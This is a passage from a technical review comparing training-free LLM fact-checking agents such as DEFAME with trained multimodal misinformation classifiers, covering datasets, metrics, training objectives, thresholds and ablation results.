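# Training-free LLM agents and trained multimodal classifiers for fact-checking: accuracy, adaptation, generalisation and data privacy

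## The task and the two kinds of system

Multimodal misinformation is false or misleading content that spreads through more than one medium at once, most often a short text with a picture. Two kinds of software can check posts for it. A trained classifier is a model that engineers have fitted to labelled examples of true and false posts by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A training-free agent is a general language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, that checks a post by searching the web and calling other programs. Engineers do not change its weights for the task. Both exist because human fact-checkers cannot keep up with the volume. *DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024), which describes an agent of the same name, quotes a figure that about 80 percent of the claims professionals check are multimodal.

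In one post, a photograph shows the grounds of a music festival covered in rubbish, and the caption dates the scene to June 2022, after a speech by the climate activist Greta Thunberg. The photograph is genuine, but it dates from 2015. The example comes from *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023), which presents a test set of such posts and a small classifier tested on it.

In their classifier, a ready-made model called CLIP turns the photograph into a list of 768 numbers and the caption into another. A small network combines the two lists and outputs a score for each possible label. This process does not supply the date of the photograph. If the network marks the post as false, this is because the pair resembles false pairs from its training, perhaps in the wording or in a loose fit between picture and text. Here the picture fits the caption well, since it shows the littered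 festival that the caption describes.

An agent such as DEFAME can look for the date by running a reverse image search, which takes an image and returns web pages where it has appeared. One reliable page from before June 2022 with the same photograph refutes the caption. The language model then writes a verdict, with reasons and links. If the search finds nothing, the agent has little more information than the classifier, and arguably less, since the classifier has learned some patterns found in false posts.

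### How a post can be false

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MMFakeBench*, divide false posts by where the falsehood lies.

- **Untrue text.** The text makes a false statement, and a real or generated image lends it support.
- **Altered or generated image.** The text is true and the picture is not. In one of their examples a true caption about boats on the Thames accompanies a generated image with the Queen's face in the water.
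- **Mismatch.** Text and image are each sound, but together they mislead. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Each Fake News is Fake in its Own Way*, give the case of a picture of the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey that illustrated posts about the Moroccan earthquake of that September.

A forged-image detector would not flag the Turkish photograph, and a text checker would not flag a true report of an earthquake in Morocco. Most older detectors handle one type of falsehood and are designed for cases where that type is already known. Liu and colleagues use the term "mixed-source detection" for the harder setting, in which any of the three types of falsehood may be present and the system is not told which.

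The types are less distinct than they appear in the list. Papadopoulos and colleagues divide mismatches into out-of-context pairs, which join a true caption to the wrong image, and miscaptioned pairs, which join a genuine image to a caption that misrepresents it. In this scheme, the festival post is miscaptioned. It fits awkwardly into the scheme of Liu and colleagues because its caption is false only about the picture. Guo and colleagues sort fakes into five classes: fabricated image, image that proves nothing, and mismatches of entity, event or time. They dropped about 60 fakes that fitted none of the five. The festival post would fit most naturally under time. A score for identifying the type of falsehood therefore means little outside the classification scheme used.

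Posts with purely decorative pictures complicate the task further. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention a claim about dead people voting, posted with a loosely related image. A good text-only checker could handle that post, so they left such cases out of their test set. Liu and colleagues, however, include many posts that pair false text with a supporting image. A system that does well on one of these datasets may therefore not do well on the other.

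### Labelling a post and checking it

Much of the research on classifiers treats the task as labelling. *The Paradigm Shift*, a survey of the field (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026), defines the traditional form of the task as a function that takes a text or an image and returns 0 for real or 1 for fake. Under this definition, a system doesn't have to give a reason for its label and can be right by accident.

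Fact-checking requires more than a fake-or-real label. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) requires a system to submit questions about the claim, together with answers from the web. A scoring program compares these with questions and answers written by human annotators. If the match falls below a set threshold, the verdict scores zero even if it is correct. *AVeriTeC* also allows four verdicts, the last two of which a fake-or-real label cannot express: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Cherry-picking covers claims that are technically true but leave out something important.

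Agents gather evidence, but researchers often score them only on the labels they assign, so high accuracy does not prove that an agent found the right evidence. Braun and colleagues, for example, report plain accuracy on AVeriTeC in their main comparison. They had to adapt their agent to produce question-and-answer pairs before it could enter a contest that used the stricter rule.

### What "training-free" means

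The term "training-free" is narrower than it sounds. It means only that nobody has adjusted any of the system's weights on labelled examples of the task. DEFAME is training-free because its backbone, the general model at its centre, is an off-the-shelf product such as GPT-4o.

The backbone was itself trained on an enormous body of text and images, which may include old hoaxes and the articles that debunked them. Some tools are trained models too. DEFAME, for example, uses GeoCLIP to estimate the country where a photograph was taken. Prompts can also include worked examples, which DEFAME uses to choose among its tools. Finally, builders can use labelled posts to decide which prompt or tools to keep. *T2Agent* (2025) presents its agent as training-free, although an optimiser picks the agent's tools for each benchmark by measured score. Labelled data therefore shape the system without changing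 its weights. Anyone buying or building an agent because it "needs no training" would benefit from knowing which labelled examples its developers looked at, and how often.

Some agents are trained. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026) describes an agent that learns to use its tools through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. *FactGuard* (2026), which deals with video, fine-tunes its model on annotated records of tool use. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task.

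Trained classifiers sometimes search the web too. MGCA, a classifier by Guo and colleagues, runs a reverse image search to find a picture's earliest date, then feeds the gap between that date and the text's date into a trained network. For the festival post, this search could provide the information that the CLIP-based classifier lacks. Having trained weights and looking things up are separate properties of a system, so a comparison that varies both at once cannot show which one caused a difference in results.

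The systems in this field can still be ordered by how much their verdicts depend on labelled examples. Those at the top of the table would change little or not at all if every labelled example were removed, and those at the bottom could not work without them.

| Kind of system | What labelled examples fix | Outside evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Nothing, unless someone tunes the prompt | None | GPT-4o told to pick a verdict |
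| Retrieval with a fixed prompt | Nothing, unless someone tunes the prompt or the steps | Look-ups in a preset order | MMD-Agent, by Liu and colleagues |
| Training-free agent | Sometimes the prompt or the set of tools | Searches that the model plans as it goes | DEFAME, by Braun and colleagues |
| Fine-tuned vision-language model | Some or all weights of a large model | In some systems | SNIFFER, a detector of out-of-context images |
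| Small fusion classifier | All the weights that combine text and image into a verdict | Usually none | The CLIP-based detector of Papadopoulos and colleagues |

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. MMD-Agent uses such a model to check the text, then the image, then whether the two match, always in that order and with help from Wikipedia. Despite its name, it is in the row above DEFAME in the table because the order of its checks is fixed. MM-VeriAgent and FactGuard combine trained weights, as in the fourth row, with tool use, as in the third.

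Ai and colleagues instead divide methods into those that freeze a large model, those that tune it, and those that reason in several steps. Their frozen group includes systems with a small trained classification layer on top of the frozen model, so a "frozen" system is not always training-free. According to them, frozen models are quick to deploy and generalise well but adapt less to the task. Tuning improves adaptation but needs more data and computing, and multi-step reasoning increases the computing needed for each verdict.

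### Measures and test sets

Suppose a system judges 100 posts, of which 80 are true and 20 false. It marks 15 posts as false, 10 of them correctly.

- **Accuracy** is the share of all posts with the right label. The system got 10 false posts and 75 true ones right, so its accuracy is 85 percent.
- **Precision** for the class "false" is the share of its alarms that were correct: 10 out of 15, or 67 percent.
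- **Recall** for the same class is the share of false posts that it caught: 10 out of 20, or 50 percent.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For "false" it comes to 0.57, and the same sum for the class "true" gives 0.91.
- **Macro-F1** is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, here 0.74.

A system that calls every post true would still reach 80 percent accuracy on these posts, but its F1 for "false" would be zero and its macro-F1 only 0.44. Accuracy can mislead in the same way on real test data. In the test portion of Guo and colleagues' AMG collection, 575 of 973 posts are real, so a program that always answers "real" gets 59 percent accuracy and a six-class macro-F1 of about 0.12. Macro-F1 has its own weakness, since it gives small classes as much weight as large ones. AMG's test portion has only 29 posts with an entity mismatch, so a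 handful of lucky guesses among them can change the average.

Six test sets recur in the comparisons between classifiers and agents:

- **AMG** contains 5,022 posts from Instagram, Twitter and Facebook, with one class for real posts and five for fakes.
- **MMFakeBench** contains 11,000 image–text pairs, many of them synthetic: 30 percent untrue text, 10 percent false images, 30 percent mismatches and 30 percent real.
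- **VERITE** contains 338 true, 324 out-of-context and 338 miscaptioned pairs, arranged so that neither the image nor the caption alone gives the answer away.
- **MOCHEG**, from *End-to-End Multimodal Fact-Checking and Explanation Generation* (2022), contains 15,601 claims with text and image evidence, for testing retrieval, verdict and explanation together.
- **AVeriTeC** contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, split by date; it is text-only.
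- **ClaimReview2024+**, by Braun and colleagues, contains 300 claims, 140 of them with images, from fact-checks that appeared after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data end. A newer backbone may have met these stories in training.

The labels can be wrong. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second group annotate 100 of their claims afresh, agreement on the verdict was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Comparisons between systems may not be fair even on a shared test set. *MMFact* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) brings together 47 detector implementations and baselines because differences in data preparation and auxiliary material make published comparisons hard to interpret.

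### The case for agents

Advocates of training-free agents expect them to adapt faster. A classifier that meets a new kind of forgery may need new labelled examples and another round of training, whereas *T2Agent* promises "rapid adaptation" through modular tools that developers can add. But adding a tool may not help with a false story that has just broken, because the agent needs a page that contradicts the story, and someone has to publish that page first. How quickly can an agent give a sound verdict on a new story, compared with the time it takes to update a classifier?

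They also expect agents to generalise, that is, to keep their accuracy on topics, sources and dates unlike those the developers had in mind. In *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs*, Chen and Shu (2023) made the early and sweeping claim that the zero-shot reasoning of language models "largely solves" the problems of shifting data and missing labels. Testing this claim means running both kinds of system on unfamiliar material to see whether an agent's accuracy falls less than a classifier's, and ruling out that the backbone remembers the answers.

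The privacy argument for agents is that they need no archive of labelled posts, and such archives are full of information about people. Guo and colleagues kept only posts about public figures or public events and anonymised user names and account numbers. An agent's developers can skip this selection and anonymisation, but the agent may send each post it checks to a search engine and to the company that runs the language model. Chen and Shu listed privacy among the aspects of language-model detectors that still needed study. It is unclear whether an agent makes it easier to comply with data protection law or moves the obligations from the training set to every check.

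## How a multimodal classifier is trained

Training a classifier starts with posts that people have already labelled true or false. Engineers convert each post into numbers, fit a network to predict the label from them, and choose the score above which the system will call a post false. Most published designs differ in how they extract and combine these numbers. The labels matter at least as much as those design choices, because the network learns whatever separates the posts marked false from those marked true.

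### Where the labels come from

Some labels come from the platforms. In *EANN*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018) used 9,528 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, about 6,700 of them for training. The false posts came from Weibo's debunking system, in which users report suspicious posts and a committee of trusted users examines them, and the real posts came from official sources such as the Xinhua news agency. A network can do well on such a collection by distinguishing the writing style of news agencies from that of other users.

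Guo and colleagues tried to make the real and fake posts in AMG more alike. They found fakes through the fact-checking sites Snopes and Check Your Fact, and collected the original posts instead of the sites' one-line summaries. The same sites yielded only 126 verified true posts, so the team added posts from outlets such as Reuters. They first chose posts that mentioned the same people and places as the fakes, then picked others at random when these ran short. Most of the real posts in AMG are therefore labelled real because the researchers trust the outlet that published them. The fact-checkers' verdicts determined which posts were fake, but 17 trained annotators labelled the type of fake, with three annotators per post and a second round for disputed cases. The resulting training set has 3,532 posts.

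Fact-checkers also use dozens of verdicts, which dataset builders have to reduce to a few classes. *MMIDR* (Wang, Lu et al., 2024) lists the conversions for its 11,184 training posts. "Mixture", "Lacks Context" and "It's A Joke" all become "rumor", "Partially True" becomes "non-rumor", and "No Evidence" becomes "unverified". A network trained on these labels cannot learn to distinguish jokes from forgeries, because both are labelled "rumor".

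Generating mismatched image-caption pairs automatically avoids most of this labour. *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking of Out-of-Context Images* (Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz, 2021) trains its classifier on NewsCLIPpings, a dataset built from captioned photographs in the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. For half of the examples, a program replaces the photograph with a similar one from another story, matching by wording, person or scene. This produces 71,072 training pairs without human verdicts. Earlier synthetic collections changed the names in captions instead, which left traces that a text-only model could detect.

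NewsCLIPpings is less realistic as a result, because even its false pairs use genuine news captions that nobody wrote to deceive. It has no examples like the post about the littered festival, where someone wrote a caption to misdescribe a picture.

### From a post to a score

An encoder is a network that turns a text or an image into a list of numbers, called a vector. For text, EANN used a small convolutional network that reads windows of one to four words. For images, it used VGG-19, an older image-recognition network. Each produced 32 numbers. Later designs replaced both with large pretrained encoders such as BERT, for text, and CLIP, for text and images. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. Engineers often keep the encoder's weights fixed and fit only the layers above it, so a few thousand labelled posts can be enough.

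Let t be the text vector and v the image vector. A simple fusion classifier joins them end to end, written [t; v], and computes

h = ReLU(W[t; v] + b)

p = σ(u · h + c)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and σ(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the score for "false". Training consists of finding values for W, b, u and c that make the scores agree with the labels. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss over N training posts,

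L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a false post and 0 for a true one. A false post with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. For a single post, the derivative of the loss with respect to the number inside σ is just p − y. The training program repeatedly nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers L. When there are more than two classes, as with AMG's six, the network outputs one probability per class and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the correct one.

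Joining the text and image vectors end to end leaves the network to learn how they relate. *RED-DOT* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) also gives the network the sum, difference and element-by-element product of the two vectors. The product is large and positive in positions where both vectors have large values of the same sign, so it directly indicates where they agree.

A classifier can also learn how much weight to give each medium. *Interpreting Multimodal Fake News Detection Models* applies this to a six-class collection of Reddit posts. The learned weights favoured text for satire and very slightly favoured the image, at 0.51, for manipulated content. Macro-F1 was only slightly higher than with plain joining, rising from 0.820 to 0.838. Such weights show which medium counted for more, but they don't identify anything wrong in it.

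### The decision threshold

The system labels a post false when its score p is greater than a chosen threshold τ. The usual default of 0.5 suits users who consider a missed falsehood and a false alarm equally bad. If a false alarm does harm A and a missed falsehood does harm M, the expected harm is lowest at τ = A ÷ (A + M). A platform that considers it four times worse to flag a true post than to miss a false one should set τ to 0.8.

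This calculation treats p as a true probability, which it seldom is in practice. About half of the training posts in the Weibo collection and in NewsCLIPpings are false, probably a far higher share than in an ordinary feed. Suppose that only 5 percent of incoming posts are false, and that true and false posts otherwise look as they did in training. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 in the balanced training data. Multiplying those odds by 5/95 gives a probability of about 32 percent. Developers can apply this correction, or choose τ on a separate set of labelled posts with a realistic share of false ones. Without either step, a label of "false, 90 percent" reflects how strongly a post resembles the false posts in training and overstates the chance that it is false.

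### Better features: EANN, CAFE and MGCA

A plain fusion network learns the vocabulary of particular events. If most training posts about Hurricane Sandy are fake, the word "Sandy" will make a true post about that storm score as more likely to be fake, and it won't help classify posts about the next storm. EANN, an early attempt to prevent this, adds an event discriminator, a second network that predicts from the fused features which training event a post is about.

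Let f, d and e be the weights of the feature extractor, the fake-news detector and the event discriminator. Let D be the cross-entropy loss on the true-or-false labels and E the cross-entropy loss on the event labels. The objective is

min over f and d, max over e: D(f, d) − λE(f, e)

with λ set to 1. Because E enters with a minus sign, maximising over e makes the discriminator better at naming the event. Minimising over f pushes the extractor the other way, towards features that lower D while making the event harder to name. A training step of size η changes the extractor's weights as follows:

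f ← f − η(∂D/∂f − λ ∂E/∂f)

In the software, a "gradient reversal layer" between the extractor and the discriminator does this. It passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the correction that travels back from the discriminator to the extractor. The discriminator is needed only during training.

The method needs an event label for every training post in addition to the truth label. For Weibo, Wang and colleagues obtained the event labels with a clustering algorithm. On their Twitter collection, where more than 70 percent of the posts concern one event, the extra term raised accuracy from 64.8 to 71.5 percent. But when one event really does attract more fakes than another, knowing the event helps to judge a post, and the extra term discourages the network from using that information.

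CAFE, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Modal Ambiguity Learning for Multimodal Fake News Detection*, addresses a different weakness: text and image, taken separately, may point to different verdicts. CAFE represents each of them as a probability distribution and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a quantity that is zero when the distributions coincide and grows as they differ. It scales this to an ambiguity score a between 0 and 1. With x for the vector that describes how text and image relate, the classifier receives

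[(1 − a)t; (1 − a)v; ax]

The network relies mainly on the text and image separately when they agree, and on the relation between them when they diverge. Training requires only true and false labels. The festival post shows a limit of this method. Its caption suits its picture, so *a* is probably low and the network relies on the wording and the picture separately, neither of which contains the photograph's date.

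MGCA, which Guo and colleagues built for AMG, supplies such missing facts as features. The language model Vicuna lists the people and places in the text, and a Baidu service identifies people, landmarks and organisations in the picture. LLaVA, a vision-language model, describes the event shown. PSCC-Net, a forgery detector, adds features that reveal editing. MGCA also calculates the gap between the dates of the image and the text. It dates the image with a Google Lens search, and the text by its publication date or a date mentioned in it, whichever is earlier. For the festival post, the gap would be about seven years. Newspapers also use archive pictures, so a gap doesn't prove deceit, and the network has to learn from labelled posts when a gap matters.

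MGCA forms five groups of features, for entities, events, search results with dates, editing traces and the image itself. Each group n has its own small classifier, which estimates the probability that the post is fake from that group alone. The system multiplies the group's features by this probability before joining them all, so a group with no sign of fakery contributes little. The training loss is

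L = L_main + (1/5) Σ L_n

where L_main is the cross-entropy of the final verdict and L_n that of each small classifier. Removing the event features cost about four points of accuracy in telling real from fake, and removing the dates a little over two.

MGCA outputs one of six classes, which is more useful than a bare score because a class such as "time inconsistency" suggests what to check. MGCA can still choose the wrong class for a post it correctly identifies as fake. In one published case, a post about an Iranian missile strike in 2018 used a picture from 2015. MGCA classified the post as fake but labelled the problem an entity mismatch, apparently because it detected no terrorists in the picture.

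### Classifiers that read retrieved evidence

Abdelnabi and colleagues had already added web search to a trained classifier in 2021. Their system, CCN, runs two searches per post. A reverse image search collects captions and page titles that have appeared with the picture, and the network compares these with the post's caption. An image search for the caption collects other pictures, which the network compares with the post's picture.

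Many results are irrelevant, so CCN weights them. It computes a vector q for the caption or image under test and, for each piece of evidence j, one vector m_j for matching and another, c_j, for content. The weights and the output are

a_j = exp(q · m_j) ÷ Σ_k exp(q · m_k)

o = q + Σ_j a_j c_j

The final layers receive such outputs for pictures, scenes, named entities and captions, along with a CLIP measure of how well the post's own image and text match. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as before, on the 71,072 NewsCLIPpings pairs. CCN also learns a vector for each of 17,148 website domains, so it can treat pages from different outlets differently.

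Users can inspect the weights a_j to see which page or picture counted most, and they get a link to follow, which no earlier fusion classifier offered. Qi, Yan and colleagues (2024) object in *SNIFFER* that highlighting an item does not explain why it signals misinformation. They are right, because a page can have a high weight whether it supports or contradicts the caption.

RED-DOT trains its network directly to select evidence. It ranks the search results by their similarity to the post and labels the top ones "relevant". For "irrelevant" examples it uses the evidence of the most similar other post in the collection, which is hard to tell apart from the relevant evidence. The network predicts the verdict and the relevance of each item together, with loss L = L_verdict + L_relevance. No one has to label relevance by hand, but the labels indicate only that an item resembles the post. Papadopoulos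 and colleagues found that one well-chosen text and one well-chosen image were enough, and that more evidence could lower accuracy.

The same paper warns about training collections whose evidence comes from fact-checkers' articles. In Factify2, a collection of claims with one article and one image each, refuted claims come with the fact-check that refutes them. Simple models score 99 to 100 percent on that class. A classifier trained this way learns to recognise debunking articles, which do not yet exist for new stories.

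*Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Model for Fake News Detection* (Li and Yu, 2026) describes a more recent design, which retrieves from its own collection of news posts. It relies on the fact that many different posts push the same underlying story, such as election fraud. A language model summarises the story behind each post, and an embedding model turns the summary into a vector. The system looks up posts with similar stories, from the same subject area and from others, and training moves the representations of related posts closer together. The model also receives similar examples alongside the post under test, so that it can classify it by analogy. This should help with new variants of old rumours, but it helps little when the collection contains no similar story. The system also gives readers no independent source to check, because it retrieves other posts rather than reports about the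 event.

### Fine-tuned vision-language models

Li and Yu's system uses a large vision-language model as its backbone. Ai and colleagues describe how such models have displaced purpose-built fusion networks, which now serve mainly as baselines. Fine-tuning a vision-language model involves the same kind of labels, but the model learns to write its answer as text, word by word, and the loss is the cross-entropy of each next word. The answer can therefore include reasons. Labelled datasets rarely contain any, so developers have another language model write them.

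SNIFFER was among the first detectors of this kind. Qi and colleagues started from InstructBLIP, which consists of an image encoder, a language model and a module connecting them, and trained only the connecting module. They first trained it on news captions, because the original model tended to write "man" where a news caption would give a name. The second stage used 71,072 examples based on NewsCLIPpings. For the mismatched half, GPT-4 received the post's caption and the true caption of the substituted photograph, and described the conflict as if it could see the picture. The matching examples all received the same stock sentence saying that the image was rightly used, so SNIFFER learned to give reasons only for "false" verdicts.

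When it checks a post, SNIFFER also uses the text of web pages found by reverse image search and combines the two findings in a final answer. Qi and colleagues report comparable results with a tenth of the training data, which would be about 7,100 labelled pairs on top of InstructBLIP's earlier training.

To train MMIDR, its developers gave GPT-3.5 each post, some search results and the correct label, and asked it to explain the label. On its own, GPT-3.5 chose the correct label for less than half of the test posts, which means many of its explanations justify verdicts it would not have reached. The developers then trained two smaller open models on these explanations with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the LoRA rank of 16 used here, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead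 of 16.8 million.

Both models were about two percentage points more accurate when they produced only a label than when they also wrote an explanation. A fluent explanation can at best give readers something to verify. One post in the MMIDR paper is about a woman who helped an old man and was then accused of knocking him down. GPT-3.5's explanation pointed to a comment saying that the story was fake. The model trained on LLaMA2 reached the same verdict, but its explanation missed the comment and criticised boilerplate from a login page, which gave readers nothing useful to verify.

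These systems each covered a narrow range of falsehoods. FKA-Owl, a 2024 detector for manipulated news images and text, gave a vision-language model forgery-specific knowledge, such as traces of image editing, as additional learned vectors. In *TRUST-VL*, Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that models specialised in one type of falsehood overfit and transfer badly to others. They trained a single model on false text, altered images and mismatches between text and images, expecting skills such as reading evidence to carry over from one type to another.

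TRUST-VL was first trained on 1.2 million image–text pairs and 665,000 synthetic conversations, then on 198,253 worked examples built from four older datasets. GPT-4o wrote a chain of reasoning for each post, first analysing the text, then describing the image, then carrying out the checks for one type of falsehood. When its conclusion contradicted the label, the developers added hints based on the correct answer until the two agreed. They checked a sample by hand and accepted 98.5 percent of it. The model also has an added module that takes a question about the suspected falsehood and extracts the relevant visual details, because a general description of a scene can easily miss an altered facial expression.

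TRUST-VL's strengths are the breadth of its training and answers that set out their steps. Its weakness is the origin of its training examples. Factify2 is one of the four collections, so TRUST-VL learned about untrue text partly from claims paired with their own debunking. *Decoupling Consistency and Conflict across MLLM Layers for Fake News Detection* (2026), which cites both SNIFFER and FKA-Owl, continues work on this kind of model by building a detector on the internal layers of a multimodal language model.

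### Comments, accounts and patterns of spread

The designs so far judge a post by its content, sometimes with outside evidence. Other classifiers also use people's reactions to the post. dEFEND, from 2019, reads a news article together with its comments and picks out the comments that best explain the verdict. GCAN, from 2020, uses the sequence of accounts that retweeted a post. It treats these accounts as points in a network, combines each account's features with those of its neighbours, and relates the result to the post's text. The final layer and the loss are the same as in the earlier designs.

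Such detectors need some or all of the following for every training post, and again for every post they check:

- the text of comments and replies, with their times;
- account details such as the number of followers;
- hashtags and counts of retweets;
- a record of who passed the post on, to whom and when.

Some labelled datasets include social context. In one of them, FakeNewsNet, Guo and colleagues count 359 posts with images in the PolitiFact part and 10,010 in the GossipCop part, which covers celebrity news. AMG omits comments and social networks.

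Reactions can carry information that is absent from the post. In the case of the old man, a commenter had supplied the refutation. But reactions take time to arrive, and the EANN paper describes social data as noisy, laborious to collect and insufficient for events that have only just begun. DELL, a text-based system from 2024, works around the delay by having a language model generate comments from different points of view. These are available immediately and expose no real user's data, but they cannot contain what an actual witness knows. Even with real reactions, a high score means only that people responded to the post much as they did to earlier hoaxes, so a true report that many readers refuse to believe could also score high.

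## How a training-free agent checks a claim

A training-free agent follows a procedure that its builders wrote as a set of prompts and a list of tools, whereas a classifier learns from labelled posts. The hard part is deciding which check to run next, when to stop, and how to combine several findings into one verdict. DEFAME leaves most of these decisions to the model. In other agents, the builders fix the order of the checks beforehand, or a search algorithm works it out for each post.

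### DEFAME's six stages

DEFAME builds a written report on each claim. Every prompt to the backbone contains the report so far and the instructions for the current stage, so the report also serves as the agent's memory. Braun and colleagues divide the work into six stages:

1. **Plan.** The model reads a list of tools, with examples of their use, and proposes as few actions as it can. The prompt tells it not to repeat earlier ones.
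2. **Execute.** The program runs the chosen tools and downloads the pages they find, including the pictures.
3. **Summarise.** The model condenses each result into a few sentences for the report. For a useless page it writes only "NONE".
4. **Develop.** The model reasons step by step from the evidence to the claim. It may use common sense but no facts from outside the report, and it has to state what information is missing.
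5. **Judge.** The model picks a verdict from the list that the benchmark allows.
6. **Justify.** The model writes one paragraph for the reader, with links to the main sources.

The fifth stage also decides whether to run another round. If the verdict is "not enough information", the program returns to planning with the longer report, for at most three rounds in total. The agent stops at the first definite verdict, even if it is a hasty one from the first round. If the third round still ends in "not enough information", the agent outputs that verdict.

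The model has four tools. Web search sends a text query to Google and returns the top three pages. Image search does the same for pictures. Reverse image search also returns up to three pages. The fourth tool, GeoCLIP, estimates the country where a photo was taken. For the tests, Braun and colleagues blocked the main fact-checking sites to keep the agent from copying published verdicts. For the same reason, they blocked all pages published after the claim when they knew its date. Someone using the agent for real work would want access to the fact-checking sites.

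### The Fico photograph

One published run concerns a photograph captioned as showing the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, being dragged into a car after he was shot. The shooting happened in May 2024, seven months after the end of GPT-4o's training data. When Braun and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step without tools, it refuted the claim because it had no supporting evidence.

Inside DEFAME, the same model could run reverse image and web searches. These found articles from CNN, Vatican News and Al Jazeera confirming that the shooting took place in Handlová on 15 May 2024 and that Fico was taken to a car. GeoCLIP instead placed the photograph in Poland or the Czech Republic. The model gave this estimate little weight against the news articles and correctly returned the verdict "supported".

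DEFAME relies on the model's judgement in each case, rather than a formula, to determine whether a strong source outweighs a weak hint. GeoCLIP outputs a list of countries with probabilities, which are often close together. In another published run, on a picture said to show Istanbul in the 1960s, the list began with Turkey at 0.26, Albania at 0.22 and Bulgaria at 0.18. The model receives this list as text, alongside its summaries of web pages.

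### What each part contributes

Braun and colleagues removed or simplified one part of the agent at a time, with GPT-4o as the backbone. Accuracy is in percent. The last column gives the average number of searches per claim on VERITE.

| Version of DEFAME | MOCHEG | VERITE, true or false | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 59.2 | 83.9 | 2.2 |
| No web search | 42.0 | 81.8 | 2.2 |
| No reverse image search | 58.2 | 73.7 | 2.3 |
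| No image search | 57.8 | 81.4 | 2.2 |
| No geolocation | 58.3 | 80.6 | 2.3 |
| One round only | 47.7 | 82.8 | 2.0 |
| Every tool once, no planning | 58.7 | 83.0 | 5.2 |
| No develop stage | 57.4 | 83.8 | 2.1 |
| Retrieved pictures not passed on | 56.1 | 82.0 | 2.3 |

The complete agent's scores varied by about half a point between runs, so the smallest differences in the table mean little. The large differences depend on the kind of claim. MOCHEG's claims are textual, and accuracy falls by 17 points without web search. Checking a VERITE claim usually means finding where a picture comes from, and accuracy falls by 10 points without reverse image search. Follow-up rounds matter a great deal on MOCHEG but hardly at all on VERITE, probably because a picture's origin tends to turn up in the first search or not at all.

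Without tools, DEFAME's backbone, GPT-4o, scored 53.7 percent on MOCHEG and 78.7 percent on VERITE. DEFAME scored lower than this on MOCHEG without web search and on VERITE without reverse image search. A likely cause is the rule against using facts from outside the agent's report, which reduces invention but makes the agent depend on its tools even when the backbone could answer correctly without them. However, these claims are older, so the backbone's training data may include the published fact-checks.

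On these two test sets, planning mainly reduces the number of steps and adds little to accuracy. An agent that ran every tool once scored at most a point lower, but it needed 5.2 searches per claim instead of 2.2, and its model had to process about 70,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of 48,000. On ClaimReview2024+, too, removing web search hurt performance more than removing any other tool.

The choice of backbone can matter more than any single tool. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, accuracy fell from 83.9 to 67.1 percent on VERITE, but only from 70.5 to 68.8 on AVeriTeC. AVeriTeC is easier for a weak model because it has no pictures and the agent searches a supplied collection known to contain the necessary evidence. Llama 4 Scout, an open model, scored 72.3 percent on VERITE and 67.0 on AVeriTeC. The much smaller LLaVA-OneVision scored 59.3 and 49.3. It often failed to write its tool requests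 in the required format and averaged only 0.9 searches per claim, so its low scores partly reflect searches that never ran. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and a current backbone would probably do better.

The prompts are also partly tailored to the test sets. Braun and colleagues added detailed rules for VERITE about what counts as out of context, and a warning for AVeriTeC not to treat missing evidence as proof either way. MOCHEG needed no additions. Anyone who adapts the agent to a new set of verdicts will probably have to write similar rules, and will need some example posts to find out which rules are necessary.

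DEFAME's main attraction is that it can follow up on what it finds and leaves a record that a person can check. In a small study with 185 ratings of reports on 36 claims, participants found DEFAME's reports about as coherent as those of GPT-4o without tools, but rated them clearly higher on whether the evidence was enough to justify the verdict. However, DEFAME requires a long chain of model calls. A check that ends after one round with two tool results takes at least six calls: one to plan, two to summarise, and one each to develop, judge and justify. A check with three such rounds takes sixteen.

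InFact, the variant that Braun and colleagues entered in the AVeriTeC contest, follows a more fixed procedure. It writes ten questions about the claim, searches for an answer to each, and derives the verdict from the answers. InFact came first among 21 systems, with accuracy close to that of the original agent on the development set. The ten questions suit the contest's scoring rule, but they require a lot of searching even when one page would settle the claim.

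### Fixed workflows: FactAgent and MMD-Agent

A developer who doesn't trust the model to plan its own steps can set them in advance. *Large Language Model Agent for Fake News Detection* (Li, Zhang and Malthouse, 2024) describes a system built this way, FactAgent, which is text-only and runs on GPT-3.5. FactAgent judges a news story from the headline and, where available, the date and the publisher's web domain.

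Four of FactAgent's six tools are prompts that draw on the model's own knowledge. The model uses them to judge whether the headline is sensational, whether it contains language errors, whether it contradicts common sense and, for political stories only, whether it promotes one side. Of the other two tools, one searches the web for conflicting reports and the other assesses the story's web domain. The model then goes through a checklist with one item per tool, and the prompt requires it to answer "real" or "fake". Every story with a known domain takes seven or eight steps, however easy it is to check.

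Half of the checklist covers patterns of wording and slant that an expert has written down and that a trained classifier would also learn from labelled posts. A carefully worded hoax passes these items, and the caption that misdated the littered festival probably would too.

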